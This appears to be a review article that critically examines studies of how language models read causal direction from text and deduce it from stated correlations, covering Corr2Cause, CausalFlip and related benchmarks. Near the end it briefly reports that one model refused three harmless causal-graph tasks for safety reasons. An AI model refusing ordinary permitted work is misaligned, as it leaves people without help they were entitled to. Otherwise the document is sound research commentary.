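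The researchers repeated the experiment with chains of 3 to 9 events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for one set of stories, and the other set used real sentences from the web. Accuracy was again lower on reversed stories, but these texts are less well controlled. For example, one reversed story by GPT-4o begins with extreme weather leading to natural disasters, then gives climate change as the cause of the extreme weather. The links come in reverse order, but the cause still comes first within each sentence.

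The web sentences in a chain do not always describe the same situation. In a chain from bankruptcy through bad credit and rejection to anger, the sentence about anger concerns a bully who resents rejection, while the sentences about credit concern rejected loan applications. A reader could fairly answer that this text gives no reason to think bankruptcy causes anger, but the scoring would count that answer as an error.

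### Stories that contradict common knowledge

To test the influence of prior knowledge, Yamin and colleagues told stories in forward order but with unlikely events. In one, a woman's stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes her unusually happy, and her happiness improves her thinking. A model that relies on the story should answer that the job led to her happiness. GPT-4o did well when the causal links agreed with its prior knowledge and poorly when they did not.

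For the CauseNet chains, the researchers asked the model whether one event typically affects the other and whether such an effect would be atypical. They classed a link as unexpected if the model answered no to the first question and yes to the second, as it did for streambank erosion leading to higher prices. They compared 100 stories that contained unexpected links with 100 that did not. The table gives percent accuracy when the model answered directly, when it reasoned step by step first, and when it wrote out the whole causal chain and the researchers read the answer from it.

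| Stories and links | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o, chain | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | Llama 3.1 8B, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, expected | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| Written by GPT-4o, unexpected | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
| Web sentences, expected | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 95.1 |
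| Web sentences, unexpected | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

Order cannot explain the low scores on unexpected links, because the cause came first in these stories, both in the text and in time. Prior knowledge is the obvious explanation, but some of the errors may also come from failing to join a chain of links. Each link in CauseNet is a claim that somebody has made, so the unexpected pairs are probably often several links apart, as erosion and prices seem to be.

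### Writing out the chain first

Having the model write out the chain also helped with reversed stories. Yamin and colleagues report that GPT-4o did about 50% better this way than with the other methods, and did as well on reversed stories as on forward ones. They don't specify whether the 50% is in percentage points.

Part of the advantage in the CauseNet experiments comes from the form of the question. The prompt listed the events in random order and asked for a single chain containing all of them. Every event in such a chain is linked to every other, so the model could get a direction wrong but could not deny a link. Denying a link is the error that prior knowledge encourages in the unexpected stories. The method also brought no clear gain on stories with common causes and common effects, where the events do not form a single chain.

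The form of the question does not explain everything, though. GPT-4o could put the events of a reversed story in the right order, which required reading the direction from sentences that told the effect first. In a further test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the story and the chain it had written, and explained that each item in the chain was a cause of every later item. GPT-4o then only had to look up two events in a list, but on reversed stories the entire gain disappeared.

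So GPT-4o could work out the direction and still fail to use it. Yamin and colleagues suspect that writing out the chain makes the model process the whole story, and that it returns to the shortcut when it is given the story again.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (October 2026) describes a mechanism that might contribute. The researchers measured and edited the internal state of language models just before they answered a question about a text. They found that the models locate a stated fact by its place in the order of mention, and that the internal positions of later facts lie closer together. This could make long stories harder for models and let the order of mention influence their answers when it should not. But the finding is about retrieving stated facts in general and does not show that models mistake the first-mentioned event for a cause.

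### Redundant text and distance

Events at opposite ends of a long chain are also far apart in the text. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of distance separately from that of word order in six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Falcon-40B.

For the word-order experiment, the researchers took causal statements from sources such as Wikipedia, news and medical literature and wrote two versions of each, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. Some models did significantly worse when the effect came first, especially in sentences with expressions such as "trigger" or "stem from" instead of "because" or "therefore". The researchers call these expressions implicit, though such wording states a causal link fairly openly.

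GPT-4o leaned towards reporting a causal link and Falcon-40B towards denying one, so models that identified more of the true links also tended to accept more false ones.

In the next experiment, the researchers added redundant text to simple causal sentences. Extra text only before or only after the sentence had little effect. Extra text on both sides lowered precision and recall somewhat, and extra text between the cause and the effect lowered them much more. Precision and recall declined gradually as the researchers widened this gap from under 10 words to as many as 150, and from one or two additional entities to nine or ten. The models missed more true links, and the false links they reported mostly involved something mentioned close by. With many entities in the gap, their answers also varied between runs.

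The researchers illustrate the problem with a report of a sudden snowfall. The report mentions a traffic jam only after describing workers clearing snow, changed bus routes and pedestrians walking carefully. The researchers expect a model to identify the pedestrians as the cause of the jam because the snow is mentioned much further from it in the text.

These results are plausible, but their size is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues present them only as graphs and do not say how many texts they used. Distance also can't explain the gap between Yamin and colleagues' forward and reversed stories, because reversing the sentence order leaves the events about as far apart as before.

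The experiments support the conclusion that these models read causal statements unreliably when the wording was unusual or the text cluttered. They do not support the broader claim that language models cannot discover causality. The models did better on clear sentences than on cluttered ones, so they had some ability to recognise causal links. Reading a link that a text already states is also different from discovering one, and a model that read stated links perfectly might still be unable to find a new cause in data.

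Wu and colleagues also argue that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes. A structural causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes alone, while a language model predicts each word from all the words before it. In a sentence where rain makes the ground wet and the wet ground makes people walk carefully, a language model predicts the careful walking from both the rain and the wet ground, even though only the wet ground causes it directly.

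The conclusion does not follow, because a model that takes a word into account can still learn that the word adds nothing to the prediction. One can factor the probabilities of any set of texts word by word, even if their writer is always right about causes. The argument shows that predicting words does not guarantee causal knowledge, but it does not rule such knowledge out.

They advise letting statistical algorithms decide which links exist and which way they run, and using language models only to guide the search. This is sensible when the variables are unfamiliar or the source text is cluttered. It is less convincing for familiar variables, since the small language models in Kitson and Constantinou's test correctly identified the direction of the links they found more often than the statistical algorithms did.

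### Reversed and missing links in research papers

Nobody seems to have repeated the reversed-story or distance experiments on the leading models of 2026. The closest results for stronger models come from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and seven other models on whole research papers.

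Each of their 292 papers contains a causal loop diagram, which shows variables joined by arrows and often includes feedback loops. The average diagram has 25 variables and 37 links. The researchers removed the diagram and explicit references to it from each paper. They then gave each model the remaining text and the number of variables, and asked it to construct the causal graph. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, compared the result with the original diagram. The table shows five of the ten models.

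| Model | Diagram links missed | Proposed links that matched the diagram, in either direction | Matched links that were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 23% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 31% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 17% | 4% |

Saklad and colleagues report that at most about 1% of matched links were reversed, but this figure appears to be a share of all proposed links, because the percentages of reversed and correctly directed links in their detailed results add up to the percentage of proposed links that matched. The last column of the table corrects for this. Either way, missing links far outnumber reversed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 27 of the 37 links in an average diagram and reversed about one link in every four diagrams.

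The low rate of reversals is encouraging, but it does not show that the models have overcome the influence of word order. The researchers did not record whether each paper mentioned the cause or the effect first, and a long paper may describe the same link several times in both orders. The models can also get many of the directions from prior knowledge. When two variables directly affect each other in a feedback loop, a reversal cannot be detected because a link in either direction is correct.

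A model can also miss a link in the diagram without misreading the text. About 12% of the variables in the diagrams do not appear in the text, even indirectly, and a model may describe the same system with different variables. By the judge's count, 88% of the links that Claude Opus 4.5 proposed had some support, although only a third matched the diagram.

To see how much the choice of variables mattered, the researchers gave the models the variable names from the diagrams. They found little improvement and concluded that causal reasoning was the main difficulty. But they compared the new scores, which covered only links, with earlier scores that covered both variables and links. On a strict count of links alone, Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 0.30 without the names and 0.55 with them. The two scoring methods differ somewhat, but the size of the gain suggests that choosing different variables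 caused a large part of the original shortfall.

Even with the names, Claude Opus 4.5 missed nearly half the links. A model can miss links even when the text supports them. In a paper on livelihoods in the Qinba Mountains of China, for example, the diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and the area of arable land to total grain output, and the text describes land and climate as fundamental to farming. DeepSeek R1 missed all three links, though it reversed none of them. It noted the rainfall in its written reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph, and it linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain.

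## Working out direction from stated correlations

A reader can sometimes work out a causal direction from a text that states only which variables are correlated. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test of this kind of deduction. The variables are named with letters, so a model cannot answer from what it has read about topics such as mountains or smoking.

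### From graphs to questions

Each item has a premise, which lists the statistical relations among two to six variables, and a claim about two of those variables. The model has to decide whether the claim follows from the premise. A program generates the items in four steps.

1. It lists every pattern of arrows without loops for a given number of variables. Three variables have 6 patterns and six variables have 5,984, not counting patterns that differ only in the variables' names.
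2. For each pattern, it works out which pairs are independent, either outright or given some of the other variables, and it groups the graphs that are Markov equivalent.
3. It turns these relations into sentences such as "A correlates with C" and "A is independent of B". An opening sentence calls the variables a closed system, which rules out hidden causes.
4. It adds a claim. The right answer is "yes" if the claim holds in every graph of the group and "no" if it fails in at least one.

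A "no" answer means that the claim does not follow from the stated correlations, though it may still be true. Each claim says one of four things about two variables: one directly causes the other, one causes the other only indirectly, they have a common effect, or they have a common cause. The collection has 207,972 items, of which 1,162 form the test set. About 15% of the test claims are valid, meaning that the right answer is "yes".

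### Two items worked by hand

In the first item, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. To find the graph, we link all three pairs and then delete the link between A and B, because they are independent. The other two links can point in four ways:

| Graph | A and B overall | A and B given C |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C ← B | correlated | independent |
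| A ← C → B | correlated | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | correlated |

Only the last graph makes A and B independent overall, so C is their common effect. "A directly causes C" is therefore true, and "C directly causes A" is false.

In the second item, all three pairs correlate, but A and B are independent given C. The first three graphs fit this premise. "A directly causes C" is true in the first graph and false in the other two, so the answer is no. "C directly causes A" is true in two of the three, but the answer is still no. A model that checks the claim against only one plausible graph will often wrongly answer yes.

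Only 3 of the 90 items with three variables have the answer "yes": A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect. All 3 come from the first premise. None of the 12 items with two variables has the answer "yes", because causation in either direction fits a single correlation.

### A longer deduction

With more variables, one known direction can settle others. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, discuss a five-variable item that asks whether A and C have a common effect. Deleting the links between independent pairs leaves A–C, B–C, A–E, B–E, C–D and A–D. The directions then follow:

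- A and B are independent overall, and both have links to C and to E. So C and E are common effects of A and B.
- B and D are independent given A and C. If D caused C, then B and D would both be causes of C, and knowing C would make them dependent. So C causes D.
- If D caused A, the arrows A → C → D → A would form a loop. So A causes D.

A and C both cause D, and the answer is yes. This procedure is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

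The same graph shows a flaw in the labels. The program counts a variable as an indirect cause only if it is not also a direct one. Because A also causes D directly, the program labels "A causes something else which causes D" as "no", even though A causes C and C causes D.

### Near-chance scores in 2023

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models and compared them by F1 rather than accuracy, because a model that always answered no would be right about 85% of the time. GPT-4 had an F1 of 29.1. The best model, at 33.4, was a version of BART, a much smaller network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Curie, an old GPT-3 model, answered yes to every claim and had an F1 of 26.4, so GPT-4 did little better than always answering yes.

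The F1 scores hide a more specific failure. The published precision, recall and accuracy for each kind of claim imply that GPT-4 accepted these shares:

| Claim | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 0% | 0% |
| Indirect cause | 44% | 15% |
| Common effect | 82% | 91% |
| Common cause | 100% | 85% |

GPT-4 rejected every direct-cause claim and accepted most claims about common effects and common causes, regardless of the premise. On common effects, it did slightly worse than chance. On direct causes, it was no better at telling true claims from false ones than in the dialogue tests, where it had tended to say yes.

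Indirect causes were the exception, though that 44% is based on only 61 valid claims. Even for indirect causes, GPT-4's answers depended on the wording. It accepted 9% of claims of the form "A causes something else which causes B" and 26% of those of the form "A is a cause for B, but not a direct one".

A more detailed prompt helped only a little. Jin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was an expert in causal inference, showed it two examples and asked it to think step by step, which raised its F1 from 21.7 to 25.4. It found 48% of the valid claims instead of 28%, but its precision fell slightly, so the main change was that it said yes more often.

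### Fine-tuning and renamed variables

After fine-tuning on the 205,734 training items, a large version of RoBERTa reached an F1 of 94.7, and LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, reached 92.0. Jin and colleagues then changed the test items without retraining the models. In one version, they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. In another, they reworded the claims, for instance changing "directly causes" to "directly affects".

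| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Renamed variables | Reworded claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 47.0 | 65.0 |

Renaming the variables is the cleaner test. The deductions above use only the pattern of dependence and independence, so they work equally well for Z, Y and X, and a model that had learned to make them would be just as accurate after the change. The fine-tuned models became less accurate, so they must have relied on something that the new letters removed. The design of the dataset gave them several such cues.

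Each six-variable premise comes with 90 claims, and Jin and colleagues drew the larger test items at random from the whole pool. Almost every six-variable premise in the test set therefore also appears in the training set with other claims. A model could learn facts about a premise from those claims and reuse them in the test. Renaming the variables would prevent this, because the premise would no longer match the one in training.

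Models may also have been able to infer the direction from the letters. The program numbers the variables so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. If the letters follow the numbers, as they do in the published examples, a claim that a later letter causes an earlier one is never valid. A model could learn to reject such claims without reading the premise, and reversing the alphabet would reverse this rule.

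The wording of the claim was a third cue. Jin and colleagues found that phrases from the indirect-cause claims, such as "a cause for", tended to go with the answer "no". After renaming, RoBERTa still identified about 70% of the valid direct-cause claims but only a quarter of the valid indirect ones. Its performance fell most on the indirect claims, which require following a chain of causes.

### What reasoning models add

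Researchers next tried to guide models through the PC algorithm in the prompt. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) split the task into fixed subquestions and passed each answer to the next subquestion. Five models improved, and the results held up when the variables were renamed or the claims reworded. But Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) report in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* that most of the F1 scores stayed below 50.

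Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They first described the whole algorithm in a single prompt. Then they tried a pipeline of four prompts that asked the model, in turn, to find the links, find the common effects, work out the remaining directions, and judge the claim. Between prompts, a program put the model's output into a standard format.

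Sun and colleagues developed a shorter procedure from their earlier work in *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025). In the first turn, the model summarizes the graph in a fixed format, with arrows where the direction is certain and plain lines where it is uncertain. In the second turn, it uses this summary to judge the claim. The model does both steps without help from another program. The table shows F1 on the standard test set.

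| Model | One prompt with instructions | With added procedure | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 48.6 | 65.3 | four prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 | four prompts |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 | four prompts |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.2 | 59.6 | graph summary |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.5 | 86.5 | graph summary |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.9 | 85.7 | graph summary |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.4 | 87.4 | graph summary |
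| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 | graph summary |

Differences in the first column between models given the same prompt come from the models. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, does as well with one prompt as o3-mini did with four. GPT-4's discrimination (d′) was 0.4 in 2023. With a single prompt, o3-mini accepted 63% of the valid claims and 5% of the invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0.

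Some of that rise comes from the instructions, which GPT-4 had not received. When Sun and colleagues replaced the instructions for the PC algorithm with a simple request for a causal analysis, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell to 36.2, even with the graph summary. But the older models that Sgouritsa and colleagues guided step by step mostly scored below 50. Good results seem to need both a capable model and a description of the method.

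Renaming the variables no longer lowers scores sharply. With a single prompt, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 73.0 on the original items in one run, 72.3 with renamed variables and 75.4 with reworded claims. With the graph summary, the figures were 86.4, 82.8 and 84.2. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a language model can deduce a causal direction from premises, because the model had no fine-tuning on Corr2Cause and its answers barely depended on which letters named the variables.

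### Why writing down the graph helps

The added procedures also use more computation. The four-prompt pipeline raised o3-mini's output from about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens (word pieces) per item, so some of its gain may come from longer reasoning. Sun and colleagues checked this for their own method by letting Qwen3.5-27B write its first-turn analysis as ordinary prose. The extra turn alone did not improve results, as F1 was 67.6, compared with 73.0 for the single prompt. The model found slightly more of the valid claims, but it accepted 71 invalid ones instead of 27. Its d′ was 2.0 with prose, 2.3 with the single prompt and 3.1 with the graph summary.

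On the five-variable item above, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning with the single prompt, wrongly deleted the link between A and D, and answered no. When it wrote the summary, it kept the link and found the common effect.

The model also relies on what the summary contains. In 192 cases, the researchers hid the premise and replaced the correct graph with another valid graph that implied the opposite answer. The model changed its answer to match in 90% of cases. When the premise was also visible, it did so in only 28%, so it can weigh a wrong graph against the evidence.

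Most of Qwen3.5-27B's remaining errors arise in building the graph. Its summary matched the correct graph exactly in 76% of the test items, and in those it judged 97% of the claims correctly. In the four-prompt pipeline, by contrast, o3-mini did worst at the last step, judging the claims. Its F1 scores were 1.00 on the links, 0.99 on the common effects, 0.95 on the remaining directions and 0.84 on the claims. The last step may be hard because the model has to consider every graph that fits the correlations.

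A non-reasoning model can fail much earlier, when deciding which links to delete. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar studied this step in Llama 3.3 70B. One statement that two variables are independent is enough to delete the link between them, but Llama tended to make errors on pairs with fewer such statements (2.9 on average, compared with 4.1 for the pairs it got right), as if repetition made the evidence stronger. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model built from the same Llama model, returned to the links repeatedly and made no errors on about 100 premises that Llama had got wrong.

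A procedure helps less as models improve, and it can lower their scores. The graph summary added 20 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 3 for GPT-5.4-mini. When the researchers forced GPT-5.4-mini to use the fixed format, it reasoned less beforehand and its F1 dropped to 74.7. On StepGame, a test of spatial deduction, two versions of GPT-5.6 answered more than 99% of questions correctly without help, but only 83% and 71% when they wrote a graph first.

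The procedure becomes useful again with more variables, at least for Qwen3.5-27B. On random graphs with seven variables, the model's F1 rose from 28 with the single prompt to 92 with the summary. On eight-variable graphs based on the medical network Asia, it rose from 9 to 60. Each score comes from a single run.

### An agent that asks about interventions

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, take the decision away from the language model. Their agent works in a loop:

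1. The language model reads the premise and proposes several possible graphs, which start out equally probable.
2. A program looks for the question about an intervention that best separates them, such as "Does C change if we set A?"
3. The language model answers the question several times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer and lowers that of the others, on the assumption that the model is right 90% of the time. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until one graph is almost certain.

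If two graphs remain, one answer raises the probability of the graph it favours from 50% to 90%, and a second answer favouring the same graph raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%.

The reported F1 scores are the highest for any method without fine-tuning. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, scored 93.2 overall, with about 95 for direct causes, 92 for indirect causes, 88 for common effects and 96 for common causes. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.7 overall and also did worst on common effects, at 80. The same models scored far lower without the loop, with GLM-5.1 at 34.2, and Roy and Parbhoo attribute the whole improvement to the loop.

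This approach may fail because the language model is given only the premise, which often does not determine what an intervention would do. In the second worked item, setting A changes C in only one of the three possible graphs. The model can only guess, but the loop treats each guess as 90% reliable and soon assigns almost all the probability to a single graph. If that graph is A → C → B, the agent will say that A directly causes C, when the right answer is no.

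The paper describes a chain and a common cause as graphs that give the same premise but need opposite answers. This is impossible on Corr2Cause, where each pair of premise and claim has only one right answer. The scores without the loop are also a weak baseline. Qwen3-30B scored only 32.8 without it, while the similar-sized Qwen3.5-27B scored 77.5 with a single prompt that explained the algorithm. Instructions might have produced much of the gain with less computation. The paper also reports 7,524 items in the test set, which actually has 1,162; 7,524 is the number of five-variable items in the training set.

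Roy and Parbhoo also made 18,000 new items with 7 to 24 variables. Their agent with GLM-5.1 was right on 83% of them in one table and 86% in another. A RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned on such items was right on 52%, and on only 35% of those with more than 20 variables. But the correct answer to every item is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. The results show how often a method accepts an invalid claim, but not whether it can find a valid direction in a large graph.

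The paper proves that a certain class of predictors cannot separate two answers whose internal representations are nearly identical, and it argues that fine-tuned and prompted language models belong to this class. This theorem does not settle the matter either, because the proof assumes that a model's internal features hardly change during training. The single-prompt scores of 85 suggest that this assumption describes reasoning models poorly, at least for graphs of up to six variables.

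### Deduced and remembered directions

A model that works out that A causes C applies a rule to premises instead of recalling a fact. It may well have learned the rule from text, since textbooks explain the PC algorithm, but it could not have learned from text whether A causes C in this item.

A model can have one of these two abilities without the other. GPT-4 recognised none of the valid direct-cause claims in Corr2Cause, yet it named the right cause in most of the specialist medical pairs described earlier. A deduction, unlike a remembered fact, also depends on the stated premises. If the first worked item did not rule out hidden variables, one hidden variable could affect A and C, and another could affect B and C. All three statements in the premise would still hold, although neither A nor B would cause C.

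When a question uses familiar variables, a model can answer from memory instead of inferring the direction of causation from the stated correlations. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn some items into everyday stories. In one, junk food and television each correlate with obesity but are independent of each other. It follows that junk food causes obesity, but a model could give that answer without reading the premise. Swapping junk food and obesity would distinguish inference from recall. If obesity and television each correlated with junk food but were independent of each other, it would follow that obesity causes people to eat junk food. A model that relied on memory would probably reject that conclusion.

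### Stated arrows and mediation in the newest models

These papers do not report Corr2Cause scores for the largest models of late 2026, but *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on related tasks. Each task comes from a randomly generated structural causal model. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story describing every link, and other prompts check the story against the graph. Many tasks also include a table of simulated data.

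In 17 tasks, the model had to recover the graph from the story. Twelve of these required the direction of every arrow, and five required only the links. Over three runs, the twelve models gave 606 perfect answers out of 612. In three of the six failures, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for safety reasons. The newest models thus read stated directions almost without error when a short text describes every link. They did not have to deduce anything from correlations, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on Corr2Cause.

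Other tasks concern mediation, the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without that change. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays fixed but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed. In the earlier chain from rainfall through road wetness to braking distance, one unit of rainfall has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.64. In the rival model, where rainfall affects braking distance only directly, the direct effect is 0.64 and the indirect effect is 0.

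In the mediation tasks, models had to estimate an effect, give its sign or say which effect was larger. These tasks made up 32 of the 200 in the harder exam and 2 of the 100 in the easier one. In the harder exam, the mediation tasks and 64 tasks on the effect of a treatment on those who received it had a combined error score of 1.00, where lower is better. Tasks on ordinary effects and how to identify them scored 0.98. The two more advanced kinds of task were therefore not much harder as a group, although their combined score could hide weaknesses in mediation.

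The models differed far more in recognising when they could not answer a question from the data. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The average effect of irrigation cannot be determined from the data without further assumptions, so a model should decline to give a figure. The most common reasoning error was to claim that such an effect could be determined, usually because a variable like the subsidy seemed to make up for the missing measurement.

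On the easier exam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly answered 98% of the discrete questions that had a determinable answer and that it chose to answer. On the rest, where the data did not determine the answer or the model declined to give one, its decision whether to answer was right only 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on both measures.

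## Telling a direct cause from a chain

A Corr2Cause premise lists every variable, so a model can check whether there is an intermediate variable between A and C. Someone who asks an ordinary question, such as whether smoking causes respiratory disease, rarely says which other variables are being considered, and whether the link is direct depends on which variables those are. The chain test in dialogue had a related problem, because the annotators had not ruled out that the first remark directly influenced the third. More recent tests name the intermediate variable in the question or hint at it through the choice of verb.

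### Two questions about the same events

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, wrote yes-or-no questions about triples of everyday events X, Y and Z. In half of their chain triples, X acts on Z only through Y. In the other half, X acts on Z directly and Y plays no part. They ask two questions about each triple:

| Triple | Does X directly cause Z? | Does X increase Y, which in turn increases Z? |
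|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | No | Yes |
| X → Z, with Y unrelated | Yes | No |

The two answers for a triple are always opposite. The answer to each kind of question is "yes" for half of the triples, so a model cannot infer the answer from the form of the question alone. The researchers also phrased half of the pairs as statements to judge, which makes it harder to rely on particular phrases.

They built sets for common causes and common effects in the same way. In one common-cause triple, the monsoon season raises both umbrella sales and traffic jams. In a contrasting triple, typing practice raises typing speed, and city budget week affects neither.

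One question from each pair went into the training set and the other into the test set, which has 1,000 questions for each of the three patterns. A model that learned only which answer goes with which events would repeat the training answer and get every test question wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, before and after three kinds of training. The first used only questions and answers. The second also trained the model to write a line of reasoning before the answer. The third began with the same lines of reasoning, but the researchers gradually stopped scoring the model on them, starting with the first words, in the hope that it would then do the reasoning internally. According to their formula, though, the model still receives the whole line as input when it is trained to predict the answer, and it still writes reasoning when tested. The table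 gives percent accuracy.

| Training | Chain | Common cause | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 52.9 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 63.9 | 52.4 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning | 69.0 | 89.2 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning gradually masked | 75.7 | 90.0 | 84.9 |

### What scores above one half show

The models seem to have learned little from answers-only training, rather than having learned the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues instead take the low scores after this training as a sign that the model was matching questions by their meaning. But a model that always copied the paired training answer would score zero, and one that copied for a share m of the questions and otherwise did as well as before training would score 61.2% × (1 − m) on chains. Any such copying would have lowered the score, but it rose slightly. The chain score of PowerMoE-3B, a model from IBM, did fall, from 50.8% to 50.0%,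 but either chance or copying on less than 2% of the questions would explain that.

A score well above one half also doesn't show that a model understands intermediate variables. In a made-up example, a model that says yes to any causal claim whose events go together would correctly accept a chain of rain, wet roads and long braking distances, and correctly reject the same chain with a chess tournament in place of the wet roads.

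| Triple | Claim | Right answer | Answer from association |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wet roads | Rain directly lengthens braking distances | No | Yes |
| With wet roads | Rain wets the roads, which lengthens braking distances | Yes | Yes |
| With chess tournament | Rain directly lengthens braking distances | Yes | Yes |
| With chess tournament | Rain leads to the tournament, which lengthens braking distances | No | No |

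This model scores 75% while accepting every false direct link. The best trained model scored 75.7% on chains, with 243 errors, but its errors may be different ones. Wang and colleagues do not report the four cases separately. About 250 of the test questions concern a false direct link, so the trained model could have accepted anywhere from none to nearly all of these links.

The same rule would score about 75% on common causes, where the models trained with reasoning reached about 90%. So they learned something beyond saying yes to associated events, but they could still have relied on association alone. A model could treat the triple as a chain or a common cause when the third event seems related to the other two, and treat the link as direct when the third event seems unrelated. This second rule could answer every question correctly without any knowledge of what causes what. A harder test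 would include triples whose events are all related even though X acts on Z directly, as in the rival rainfall model, where rainfall affects wetness and braking distance separately.

Some of the structure can also be inferred from the split. If a training question establishes that X does not directly cause Z, the triple must be a chain, so the answer to the test question about the same triple must be yes. The written reasoning makes this easier to learn because it makes the structure nearly explicit. In the common-cause set, for example, the reasoning includes the statement that there is no directed path from X to Y and that adjusting for Z removes the remaining connection. A model could memorize which triples came with that statement. Testing it on entirely new triples would show whether it had learned anything more general.

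Both models trained with reasoning did worst on chains, although the untrained model did better on chains than on common causes. This suggests that separating direct from indirect effects is hard to learn, but the sets use different events, so their difficulty may differ for other reasons.

### An irrelevant prefix

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. On chains, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 54.7% with written reasoning and from 75.7% to 69.2% with masked reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, it fell 16 points with written reasoning and 9 with masked reasoning. They conclude that masking makes a model rely less on surface meaning.

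A simpler possible explanation is that the difference comes from what each model was trained to reproduce, rather than from how either one reasons about causes. Masking starts with the earliest words, and the irrelevant passage comes first, so the masked model soon stops learning to reproduce that passage while the other model has to keep learning it.

The researchers also compared the models' internal states at the end of a question. On chains, the masked model's state had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that of the written-reasoning model (1 means two states point the same way) and 0.14 with that of the answers-only model. They see this as evidence that the masked model had internalised the reasoning. But one would expect this pattern even if it hadn't, because the masked and written-reasoning models were both about to write a line of reasoning, while the answers-only model was about to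 write "yes" or "no".

### Graphs built from questions about pairs

Researchers who want a language model to draw a whole causal graph often ask it about two variables at a time and add a link for every yes. As Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, point out, this can produce a wrong graph even if every answer is right. Their example is the chain smoking → lung damage → respiratory disease:

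| Question | Right answer | Link added | In the true graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does smoking cause lung damage? | Yes | smoking → lung damage | Yes |
| Does lung damage cause respiratory disease? | Yes | lung damage → respiratory disease | Yes |
| Does smoking cause respiratory disease? | Yes | smoking → respiratory disease | No |

If a question leaves out lung damage, asking about a "direct" cause does not help identify the chain, because smoking is then a direct cause among the variables the question names.

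Vashishtha and colleagues imagine a perfect expert who knows the whole graph and reports a link whenever one variable affects another by a route that avoids the other variables named in the question. If each question names only two variables, the expert finds every true link and reverses none. The number of false links is the sum, over all variables X, of

(number of variables that X affects) − (number that X affects directly).

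Smoking affects lung damage directly and respiratory disease only indirectly, so it contributes one false link, from smoking to respiratory disease. The other two variables contribute none. A chain of n variables produces (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 false links, which is 36 for a chain of ten.

*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* reports that GPT-4o, when asked about pairs of variables, found all eight links in the medical graph Asia, but only 42% of the links it proposed were correct. The paper calls such behaviour overly optimistic. But the formula gives ten false links even for a perfect expert, so only 8 of the expert's 18 proposed links, or 44%, would be correct. GPT-4o made about 11 errors, and nearly all of them could be indirect effects that it had correctly recognised as effects.

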